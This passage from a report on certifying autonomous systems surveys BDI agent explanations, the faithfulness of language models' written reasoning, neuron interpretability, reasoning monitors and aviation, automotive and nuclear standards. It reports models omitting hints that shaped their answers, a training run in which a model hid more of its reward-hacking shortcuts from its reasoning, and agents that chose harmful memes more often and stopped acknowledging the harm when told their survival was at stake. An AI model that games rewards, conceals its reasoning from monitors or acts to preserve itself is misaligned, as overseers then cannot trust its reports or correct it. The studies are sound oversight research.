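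Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer had earlier asked 20 trainees which of four types of explanation they found most useful for understanding virtual characters in a training exercise (*Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, 2010). Winikoff and Sidorenko note that those trainees rarely chose links either. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* cites two more small studies, with 30 and 38 people, in which readers often preferred explanations that gave the goal of an action. The researchers who ran the larger study suspected that readers preferred these explanations because they were longer and more detailed.

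All these results concern what people prefer, and none shows that people understood the agent better. Winikoff and Sidorenko measured comprehensibility by asking participants whether they agreed with the statement "I understand this explanation", which is about the explanation rather than SAM. Someone could agree completely and still be unable to predict what SAM will do tomorrow if a bicycle is available. To measure understanding, researchers could ask participants to predict the agent's next choice, or give some of them explanations from a faulty agent and count how many notice the fault.

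The ratings also do not show whether an explanation is faithful or invented. An explanation counted as believable if participants could imagine a human giving it, and a plausible but invented one might score just as well.

The evidence about trust is similarly limited. Among 74 participants, trust in SAM correlated at 0.46 with general trust in technology. Winikoff and Sidorenko find this encouraging, because a stronger correlation would have left little room for explanations to affect trust. But every participant saw explanations, so the survey cannot show whether explanations increased trust. It also did not test whether people trust a bad agent less after reading its explanations, as a certifier would want.

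### Written reasoning from language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using its weights to compute each token from all the text so far. The written reasoning is therefore part of the input for the answer and can influence it. But as an explanation of the answer it may be incomplete, because the network may also use information that it never puts into words.

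The guard `~B obstacle` prevents the obstacle robot's agent from choosing to follow the path when it believes there is an obstacle. No rule prevents a language model controlling the same robot from writing "There is an obstacle, so I must stop" and then giving the command to follow the path, although training makes this unlikely.

In *MemeEconomy* (2026), language models choose which memes to post on a simulated social network. In each round they write under the headings of a BDI agent, first stating their beliefs, including whether a meme is harmful, and then their priorities and their choice. When the experimenters told the agents that their survival was at stake, some chose harmful memes more often but stopped acknowledging the harm. *MemeEconomy* therefore treats the written beliefs and desires as behaviour to compare with the agents' choices, not as a record of what produced those choices.

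#### Hints that models did not mention

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) measured how often models leave out something that affected their answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced the answer, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

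At such rates, a certifier learns very little when an answer doesn't mention a hint. Suppose a model relies on a hint in half of 200 answers and mentions it in 25% of those. Of the 175 answers that don't mention the hint, the model relied on it in 75 and not in the other 100. A certifier who saw no mention would therefore lower the estimated probability that the model used the hint only from 50% to 43%.

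A mention is much more informative, since a model is unlikely to mention a hint that did not affect its answer. But the experiment covers only influences that researchers planted, so it is unknown how often the models left out others.

#### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Training can also change how much a model reveals. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to get a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

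Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions reflect how many the model took, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it took without mentioning them rose fourfold, from about 11 to 46. It still mentioned the other 80.

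This was a small run, and Google did not use the resulting model in any product. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the model's reasoning, that reasoning mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This comparison supports Google's view that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise the content of a model's reasoning.

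The models in Anthropic's experiment are now old, but the written reasoning of newer models may be less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model needs to write out intermediate steps to solve a problem, those steps probably reveal something about how it reached the answer. But a model that doesn't need them could write different steps, or none, and still reach the same answer.

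### Is a neural network really unreadable?

Researchers can also look inside the network instead of relying on what it writes. The argument for rational agents assumes that researchers would find no readable reasons there. Recent research makes the strongest form of this assumption harder to defend.

A neuron in a network computes a single number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. For years many researchers thought that most neurons mixed unrelated concepts. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers had misread such examples. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of the argument, drawn from a report in *MIT Technology Review*, this neuron detected a V shape shared by cats and cars.

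Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He calls his conclusion a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

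Two other studies give this view some experimental support. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A second model given a description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, in a comparison with random text. That comparison is fairly easy, and a certifier would care more about similar cases, such as a pedestrian and a picture of one on a bus. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

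Knowing what each neuron does is far from knowing why the network made a decision. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so the basis for even a simple answer is usually spread across the network. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This left 320 active neurons in each layer for each token. In a network with 40 such layers, an explanation of one token could involve 12,800 neurons, compared with the five rows in the intention to get a meal.

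The number of neurons needed may also grow with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same error limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number increased about twentyfold.

Other researchers doubt the optimistic reading. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% may measure different things, since a programmer can know what every instruction in a large program does without knowing what the whole program will do.

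#### Translating internal activity into text

Lindsey's team at Anthropic once aimed mainly to explain fully how networks work by breaking them down into understandable parts. It has moved towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months, partly because a full explanation has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

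Lindsey reports better progress with tools that translate a network's internal activity into text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present preliminary work in *Circuits Updates* on a related technique, which produces words for the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. If someone asks a model for the capital of the country where the Danube begins, the tool might show "Germany" in a middle layer before the model answers "Berlin", even if the model never writes "Germany".

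Such a readout can reveal a step missing from the written reasoning, but unlike an explanation built from a plan's guard, it is not guaranteed to be faithful. The tool interprets numbers inside the model as a word like "Germany", and it may choose the wrong word or find a concept that played no part in the answer. Researchers can test this by replacing the internal pattern for Germany with the one for France and checking whether the answer changes to "Paris".

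Anthropic already bases some of the monitors for its deployed models on these translation tools, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

### What a certifier could use now

For a BDI agent, a certifier could ask for the program, the interpreter's rule for choosing plans and a log of the agent's beliefs at each decision. An engineer can then test a stated reason by restoring the logged state, changing one belief and running the agent again. If Jo still goes to the shop while believing that Ann is in her office, Ann's absence was not the reason. If the decision changes, the certifier knows that the belief mattered and can ask for evidence that it was true.

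A certifier could use a language model's written reasoning to find problems but should not treat it as proof that there are none. In Google's run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts after the faulty training, so reading its reasoning would have uncovered many of them. The applicant should disclose whether training rewarded or penalised the text of the reasoning. The applicant could also repeat the hint experiment on the model it wants to use, testing influences that matter in the application. For the hospital robot, these might include a note that one ward complains more than the others.

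Monitors that read a model's internal activity could provide a further warning. The applicant would have to show how often the monitors detect planted problems and how often they raise false alarms. Because monitors can miss problems, a safety rule that must always hold still needs a guard or shield that works regardless of the model's reasons.

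## What certifiers ask for and accept

There is no public record of a regulator approving an autonomous machine because engineers had verified a rational agent inside it, or of a regulator refusing a machine with such an agent. The VEC123 aircraft, whose agent passed checks against the Rules of the Air, flew only in a simulator. The best evidence on whether certifiers give weight to readable reasons therefore comes from the rules and standards they apply and the approvals they have given to other machines.

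Most of these standards are ordinary text for human readers, with little about autonomy. Even guidance that favours readable reasons can be too vague to apply. *Ethically Aligned Design*, which the engineering association IEEE released in 2019, recommends that people always be able to discover the basis of a machine's decision and that the machine's reasoning be mathematically verifiable. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi, Rozier and their co-authors conclude that nobody can yet certify a machine against this recommendation, because nobody can turn it into precise requirements.

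### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher, Mascardi and their co-authors propose to make certification manageable by dividing a machine's behaviour into three layers:

| Layer | What it handles | Example in an aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Continuous responses to the surroundings | The autopilot |
| Rules | Normal situations, for which written rules exist | The Rules of the Air |
| Principles | Unexpected situations, in which no rule fits or a rule should be broken | Airmanship |

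The layers separate kinds of decision, so one rational agent can handle both rules and principles. Some machines, such as robot vacuum cleaners, need no principles because they can switch themselves off when they get stuck or overheat, which an aircraft cannot do in flight.

The distinction matters when a machine breaks a rule. One car may exceed the speed limit because it has a false belief about the limit, and another because it believes speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. The first car needs a better source of information. For the second, a certifier has to decide whether the exception is acceptable, and the answer may depend on the country. According to the paper describing the framework, German law at the time did not allow drivers to break the speed limit even to save a life.

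The authors also compared ways of verifying each layer. They knew of no proposal for testing the principles layer, but researchers had already applied program model checking to it. This supports the case for rational agents, although the research consisted of small prototypes.

### Putting software through a pilot's licence

Regulators already approve decision-makers when they license people. The framework uses this to find out what a certifier should ask of software that takes over a person's job. For a pilot, the licensing requirements might translate like this:

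| What a pilot needs | How a certifier could assess the software |
|---|---|
| Physical skill, such as the fine adjustments for a landing | Simulation, and tests of each component skill |
| Knowledge of flying, such as how to interpret notices about closed runways | Scenarios that require the knowledge, or a proof that a property always holds |
| Knowledge of regulations, such as restrictions on airspace | The same |
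| A sense of which rules matter most | A proof about the program's priorities if they are explicit, and otherwise scenarios |

A written exam would not work, because software could memorise the answers without being able to apply them.

Readable reasons have a definite advantage in the last row. Suppose an unmanned aircraft is about to crash and can reach an unpopulated area only by crossing a virtual boundary it is forbidden to cross. It should warn air traffic control and cross the boundary rather than crash into a town. If the program states this priority, a model checker can test it in every situation the environment model allows. If a neural network makes the choice, the certifier can test only a sample of scenarios. The framework accepts both kinds of evidence, so approval does not require readable reasons.

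After the licence itself, a certifier would consider three further matters:

- **Abilities that nobody examines.** Examiners assume that a pilot knows passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, recognises an alarming noise, and wants to stay alive. Engineers have to turn each such assumption into a requirement for the software.
- **Laws and justified exceptions.** The certifier needs to know which rules the machine may break and how to rank the possible harms. For example, a falling drone should hit a pile of rubbish rather than the car parked next to it.
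- **Controls designed for people.** A cockpit assumes human hands and human reaction times. Engineers can let the software use the same controls, add new connections for it, or replace the controls.

The list of pilots' abilities that certifiers don't examine has no obvious end. For example, a pilot would notice if a wing fell off, but no regulation requires anyone to keep checking that both wings are attached. In one real incident, an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts, and the pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely. An agent with a separate plan for each alert might respond to all of them and never identify the cause. Reading the plans could help a reviewer notice this gap, but no method shows that the reviewer has found every gap.

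Regulators would also have to state how much useful work they expect from a system. An automated air traffic controller could avoid all conflicts in the air by grounding every aircraft. To rule this out, the authors suggest requirements such as a maximum wait for permission to take off. They present the whole method as an outline that needs refining through use.

### Breaking a rule when the alternatives are worse

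The principles layer is the hardest to certify, because a machine that may break rules could break them for bad reasons. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) states the aim as ensuring that a system breaks rules only for justifiably ethical reasons. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, showed how to verify this for a BDI agent. They proved that their agent chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan".

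An earlier paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describes a prototype in detail. It extends the Gwendolen language and controls an unmanned aircraft as follows:

1. The agent normally uses plans that obey the Rules of the Air.
2. If no plan applies, or the agent has tried every suitable plan without success, it asks an external planner for new ones.
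3. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns that it might violate. Each concern has a rank, and a higher number means a worse violation.
4. The agent compares the worst concern of each plan and prefers the plan whose worst concern has the lower rank. If two plans tie, it compares how many concerns they violate at that rank, then moves down to the next rank.

In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and has no safe landing site. The planner returns three plans:

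| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), the 500-foot rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), the 500-foot rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), the 500-foot rule (2) |

The agent rejects the field with people because harm to people has the highest rank. The other two plans tie at rank 4, but the field with power lines also has a concern at rank 3, so the agent lands on the road. The ranking always leaves the agent an option, whereas Fisher's rule against intending anything that leads to a bad outcome would have forbidden all three plans.

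#### What the proof covers

Dennis and colleagues verified a different scenario, in which an intruder approaches head-on and keeps matching the aircraft's evasive turns. After the normal right turn fails, the planner generates three plans. Turning left breaks the rule to turn right, and returning to base risks hitting an aircraft. An emergency landing risks hitting an aircraft or objects on the ground, and it breaks the 500-foot rule.

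The model checker AJPF let each plan succeed or fail and let the intruder appear or vanish at any time. The researchers checked one formula for each concern. For a collision with an aircraft, it amounts to

□(B concern(aircraft) ⇒ B others_violate(aircraft))

If the agent believes that its chosen plan risks hitting an aircraft, it also believes that every untried plan carries the same risk. If the chosen plan violates a lesser concern, every untried plan must violate that concern or a more serious one. Each check explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

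These four formulas do not quite establish that the agent makes the best choice. Suppose the left turn has failed and the agent picks the emergency landing instead of returning to base. All four formulas still hold, because returning to base also risks hitting an aircraft, but the landing adds two violations for no benefit. Dennis and colleagues note that more formulas of this kind could establish that the agent always picks the most ethical plan, and a certifier should ask for them.

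Another example in the paper shows why such formulas are useful. An aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and it can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue into a manned aircraft. The text ranks a collision with the manned aircraft as the worst outcome, but the printed program has the ranks in reverse order, so an agent that followed them would continue into the manned aircraft. This may be only a slip in the listing. If it were in the real program, a formula like the one above would expose it, because it names the worst concern directly instead of relying on the ranks.

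The proof depends on the planner's labels. If the planner fails to detect people in a field, the agent may land among them even though the theorem remains true. In the prototype, the researchers wrote the planner's outputs by hand for each scenario. The ranking also doesn't account for the size or likelihood of a harm, so a slight risk to one person ranks the same as near-certain harm to a hundred.

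#### The house that would not evacuate

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) use an example from their own software to argue that an explicit ethical policy needs verification even though the people affected can read and approve it.

A smart home can respond to a fire at night by switching on the lights and starting an evacuation. In the model, people's safety has a value of +10 and having the lights on has a value of −1, because they use electricity. The total is positive, so the designers expected the house to start the evacuation. But they had programmed it to follow the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology under which a harmful consequence may never be the means to a good one. People need light to find their way out, so the lights, which count as a harm in the model, are a means to their safety. The program therefore classified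 the evacuation as impermissible.

Every line of this model looks reasonable, so a householder could easily approve it. Dennis and Fisher recommend checking both that the program follows its ethical theory correctly, as the aircraft proofs do, and that the theory gives acceptable results in particular situations, such as that the house always evacuates in a fire. The smart home would pass the first check and fail the second. The original designers could not agree on how to correct the model, although Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights being on.

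### What aviation guidance credits

In civil aviation, the main route to software approval is DO-178C, a guidance document from the American standards body RTCA. It grades software by the worst effect a failure could have, from catastrophic to none. The higher the grade, the more evidence the applicant needs about how engineers wrote, reviewed and tested the code. Engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement.

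A supplement, DO-333, lets applicants use formal methods for some of this evidence. A proof can replace certain reviews and tests if the applicant justifies the method, states its assumptions and shows that the tools are trustworthy. Some tests on the real hardware are still necessary.

A model-checking result about an agent could therefore count towards approval as a proof, just as a proof about conventional braking software could. DO-333 gives no extra credit for explicit beliefs or goals. The agent's structure does make tracing easier than in a neural network, where individual weights can't be linked to requirements, because a reviewer can link the agent's plan for avoiding an intruder to one of the Rules of the Air.

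DO-178C is ultimately about the code that runs on the aircraft, so an applicant would still need evidence that the interpreter on board behaves like the one in AJPF. Fisher, Mascardi and their co-authors note that these documents contain relatively little about autonomous operation. An engineer can use them to show that an agent meets its requirements, but not to decide when the agent should break a rule.

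### European rules for AI in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing separate requirements for AI. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, containing what it calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the group that helped draft the proposal included the US Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing, Thales and Amazon, and that consultation was due to close in February.

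Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the proposal as the first of two steps, with a second planned for 2026. In September 2026, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the agency as still moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

EASA sorts AI into three levels. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it works together with a person, and at Level 3 it acts with much greater autonomy. NPA 2025-07 prepares the industry for the first two levels, but an agent that replaced the pilot would belong at Level 3. Guidance for that level is in the third issue of EASA's Concept Paper on AI. According to EASA, this issue also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI for the first time. Rational agents are a form of symbolic AI, so the AI guidance covers them even though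 their rules are readable.

The Concept Paper is not binding, and in September 2026 EASA (2026) still called the third issue a proposal. The agency describes its approach as human-centred, risk-based, and covering a system's whole life. A risk-based approach gives applicants no automatic advantage for using a readable program, though such a program may make the required evidence easier to produce.

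A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aerospace, has also worked on a standard for developing machine learning components, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. It was still a draft in mid-2025. It extends the approach of DO-178C to collecting data and training models, and its first version covers only models that finish learning before they enter service. Under such a standard, a manufacturer could seek approval for a neural network by documenting how engineers built and tested it, without extracting a reason for each decision.

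### Standards for run-time assurance and transparency

Engineers can also avoid certifying a complicated component in full. ASTM F3269, a 2017 standard practice for aircraft, describes run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the component and, if the aircraft approaches a safety limit, a switch hands control to a simpler function that engineers have assured to a high standard. Like a shield, this arrangement works regardless of what happens inside the complicated component.

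A verified agent could be either the supervised component or the monitor. The proof about its decisions is central to the safety argument if the agent is the monitor, but hardly needed if it is the component being supervised. As a monitor, the agent can also remain small enough to check. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) suggests using a BDI agent as this kind of monitor, an independent safety system that intercepts unsafe actions.

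IEEE 7009 covers fail-safe design, and IEEE 7001 defines measurable levels of transparency, so an assessor can judge how well people can find out why a machine acted. Luckcuck listed both standards as under development in 2020, and IEEE has since published them. IEEE 7001 comes closest to directly requiring readable reasons. However, Fisher, Mascardi and their co-authors warn that regulators never use many existing standards, so publication alone does not make transparency a condition of approval.

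### Cars, forklifts and nuclear sites

ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, is the main standard for the safety of electronics and software in road vehicles. It covers hazards caused by malfunctioning components. A car that correctly follows a badly chosen plan has not malfunctioned in this sense, so a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from inadequate design or perception. Fisher, Mascardi and their co-authors consider existing techniques and regulations sufficient for a car's reactions and rules, but not for its principles, where someone first has to write requirements for situations such as a high risk of collision combined with doubtful sensor data.

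The rules for other machines have recently changed. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague of the driver and does not brake. The driver has no record that shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. A log of an agent's beliefs would help to establish this.

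EU law does not yet guarantee such a record for machinery. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that received final approval from the EU Council in June 2026, took machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies directly to high-risk systems. Ståhl and Romani report that the European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the separate regulation on machinery. Until then, manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act, but those standards cannot add protections the law does not provide.

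The clearest support for readable reasons from within a regulator comes from staff of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, who co-wrote a set of principles for robots in hazardous places. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* reports that these principles call for autonomous components to be "as transparent and verifiable as possible". They are advisory. Under the regulator's own Safety Assessment Principles, the developer of a computer-based safety system must show that it followed good practice throughout, and the finished system must be examined independently. Model checking by a separate team could contribute to that examination.

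The industry also has an established way to limit its dependence on AI, which is to use a separate safety system. In a case study by Farrell and colleagues, a wheeled robot inspects radioactive areas and takes photographs. Its safety system is physically separate from its control system and has enough redundancy to keep working if a part fails. Farrell and colleagues report that the industry still makes limited use of AI because it is difficult to show that AI is safe for specific operations.

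### Approvals won with other evidence

Certifiers accept formal proof in the railway industry. Authorities require developers of safety-critical railway software to apply known best practice, which includes formal methods. Because proofs are expensive, developers usually reserve them for the most critical functions, mainly signalling and braking. These functions follow precise rules on protected tracks and do not involve an agent's beliefs or goals. By 2020, driverless metro trains in Nuremberg had run for more than a decade without an accident, but they rarely face the unexpected situations that would require principles.

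Companies have brought driverless taxis to the public mainly by providing evidence of how the cars perform. In California, they first tested their cars on public roads under permits and reported collisions to the state. In August 2023, regulators allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Waymo's safety case includes hazard analysis, simulation and its driving record, and the company publicly compares its crash rate with that of human drivers. None of this requires the software to produce a reason for each decision.

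Approval based on outcomes also depends on companies reporting those outcomes honestly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, about three weeks after one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian. The approval had depended on a record with no such event. Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million fine for failing to fully disclose the crash.

A regulator could also combine a narrow task with supervision that loosens in stages. Suppose it allowed an AI to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments for the skin. Doctors might check the AI's decisions as follows:

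| Patients | What doctors do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Review decisions afterwards |
| After that | Check a weekly sample |

The short list works like a guard in an agent program because it limits the harm the AI can do, whatever it chooses. The checks provide evidence about how well it chooses. If a machine makes no mistakes in n independent cases, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. If it makes none with the first 100 patients, its error rate is probably below 3%, and if it makes none with the first 500, the limit falls to 0.6%. These figures apply only if later patients resemble earlier ones and the company does not change the model.

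Farrell and colleagues describe DAISY, a medical system that helps to assess patients in emergency departments. Its designers used readable rules from clinicians so that people could examine and verify its decisions, and it leaves the final judgement to a clinician. DAISY is still a proof of concept, and nobody has yet evaluated it with real patients. Readable rules are therefore not sufficient to get a system into use, nor are they necessary, since driverless taxis already carry passengers without having to state their reasons.

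### Why regulators ask for process or outcomes

The same calculation helps to explain why aviation authorities rely so heavily on how engineers develop software, while other regulators can wait for results. The table shows how long a record without failures must be to support each claim with 95% confidence:

| Claim | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |
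| Fewer than 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate for human drivers | 250 million miles |
| Fewer than 3 wrong prescriptions in 100 | 100 prescriptions |

When the failure of a system on a large airliner would be catastrophic, the usual target is one failure per billion hours. A thousand aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years to show that a system meets this target, so authorities have to judge the software by how it was developed and analyzed. A large taxi fleet can drive 250 million miles, but it has to carry passengers before the evidence is complete. A doctor can check a prescribing AI's prescriptions before patients receive them, so a regulator could collect the first evidence about the AI with little risk.

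Evidence about outcomes covers the whole machine, including sensor errors, faults in the agent and hazards that no engineer thought of. It is weakest for rare events, and every software update makes the earlier record less relevant. A proof about an agent covers only the agent, but it covers rare combinations of beliefs as thoroughly as common ones, and engineers can repeat it after an update. A regulator has good reason to want both for a machine that may cause a disaster in a situation it meets once in ten years.

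### What remains to be built

Farrell and colleagues' report appeared in June 2026 and grew out of a workshop two years earlier, where the participants included Fisher and Dennis. It concludes that existing standards do not suit systems that learn, adapt and work in open surroundings. The participants also expected that regulators would take a long time to convince. The report sets out what researchers should produce and when:

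| Period | Examples |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | Shared test cases, common terminology, templates for evidence |
| 10 to 20 years | Reusable patterns for safety arguments, tools that work together |
| More than 20 years | Broad acceptance by regulators, certified systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning |

These are researchers' goals, and regulators have not committed to them. Regulators may move faster if industry presses them. Still, a workshop report puts broad acceptance at least twenty years away, and the workshop's participants included people who have promoted verifiable agents for more than a decade.

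Some gaps are fairly modest, such as the lack of a template for evidence. Without one, each applicant has to work out how to present a model-checking result, and each certifier how to judge it. Other problems still need research. A safety case for a driverless car might combine a proof about the agent, error rates for the camera and a record of test drives. Farrell and colleagues ask how a certifier could tell whether these methods all verify the same property, and how much confidence each should add. If the proof uses "pedestrian ahead" for anyone within 50 metres and the camera tests count only people within 30, the tests don't cover people between 30 and 50 metres away, and a certifier couldn't see this from either result alone.
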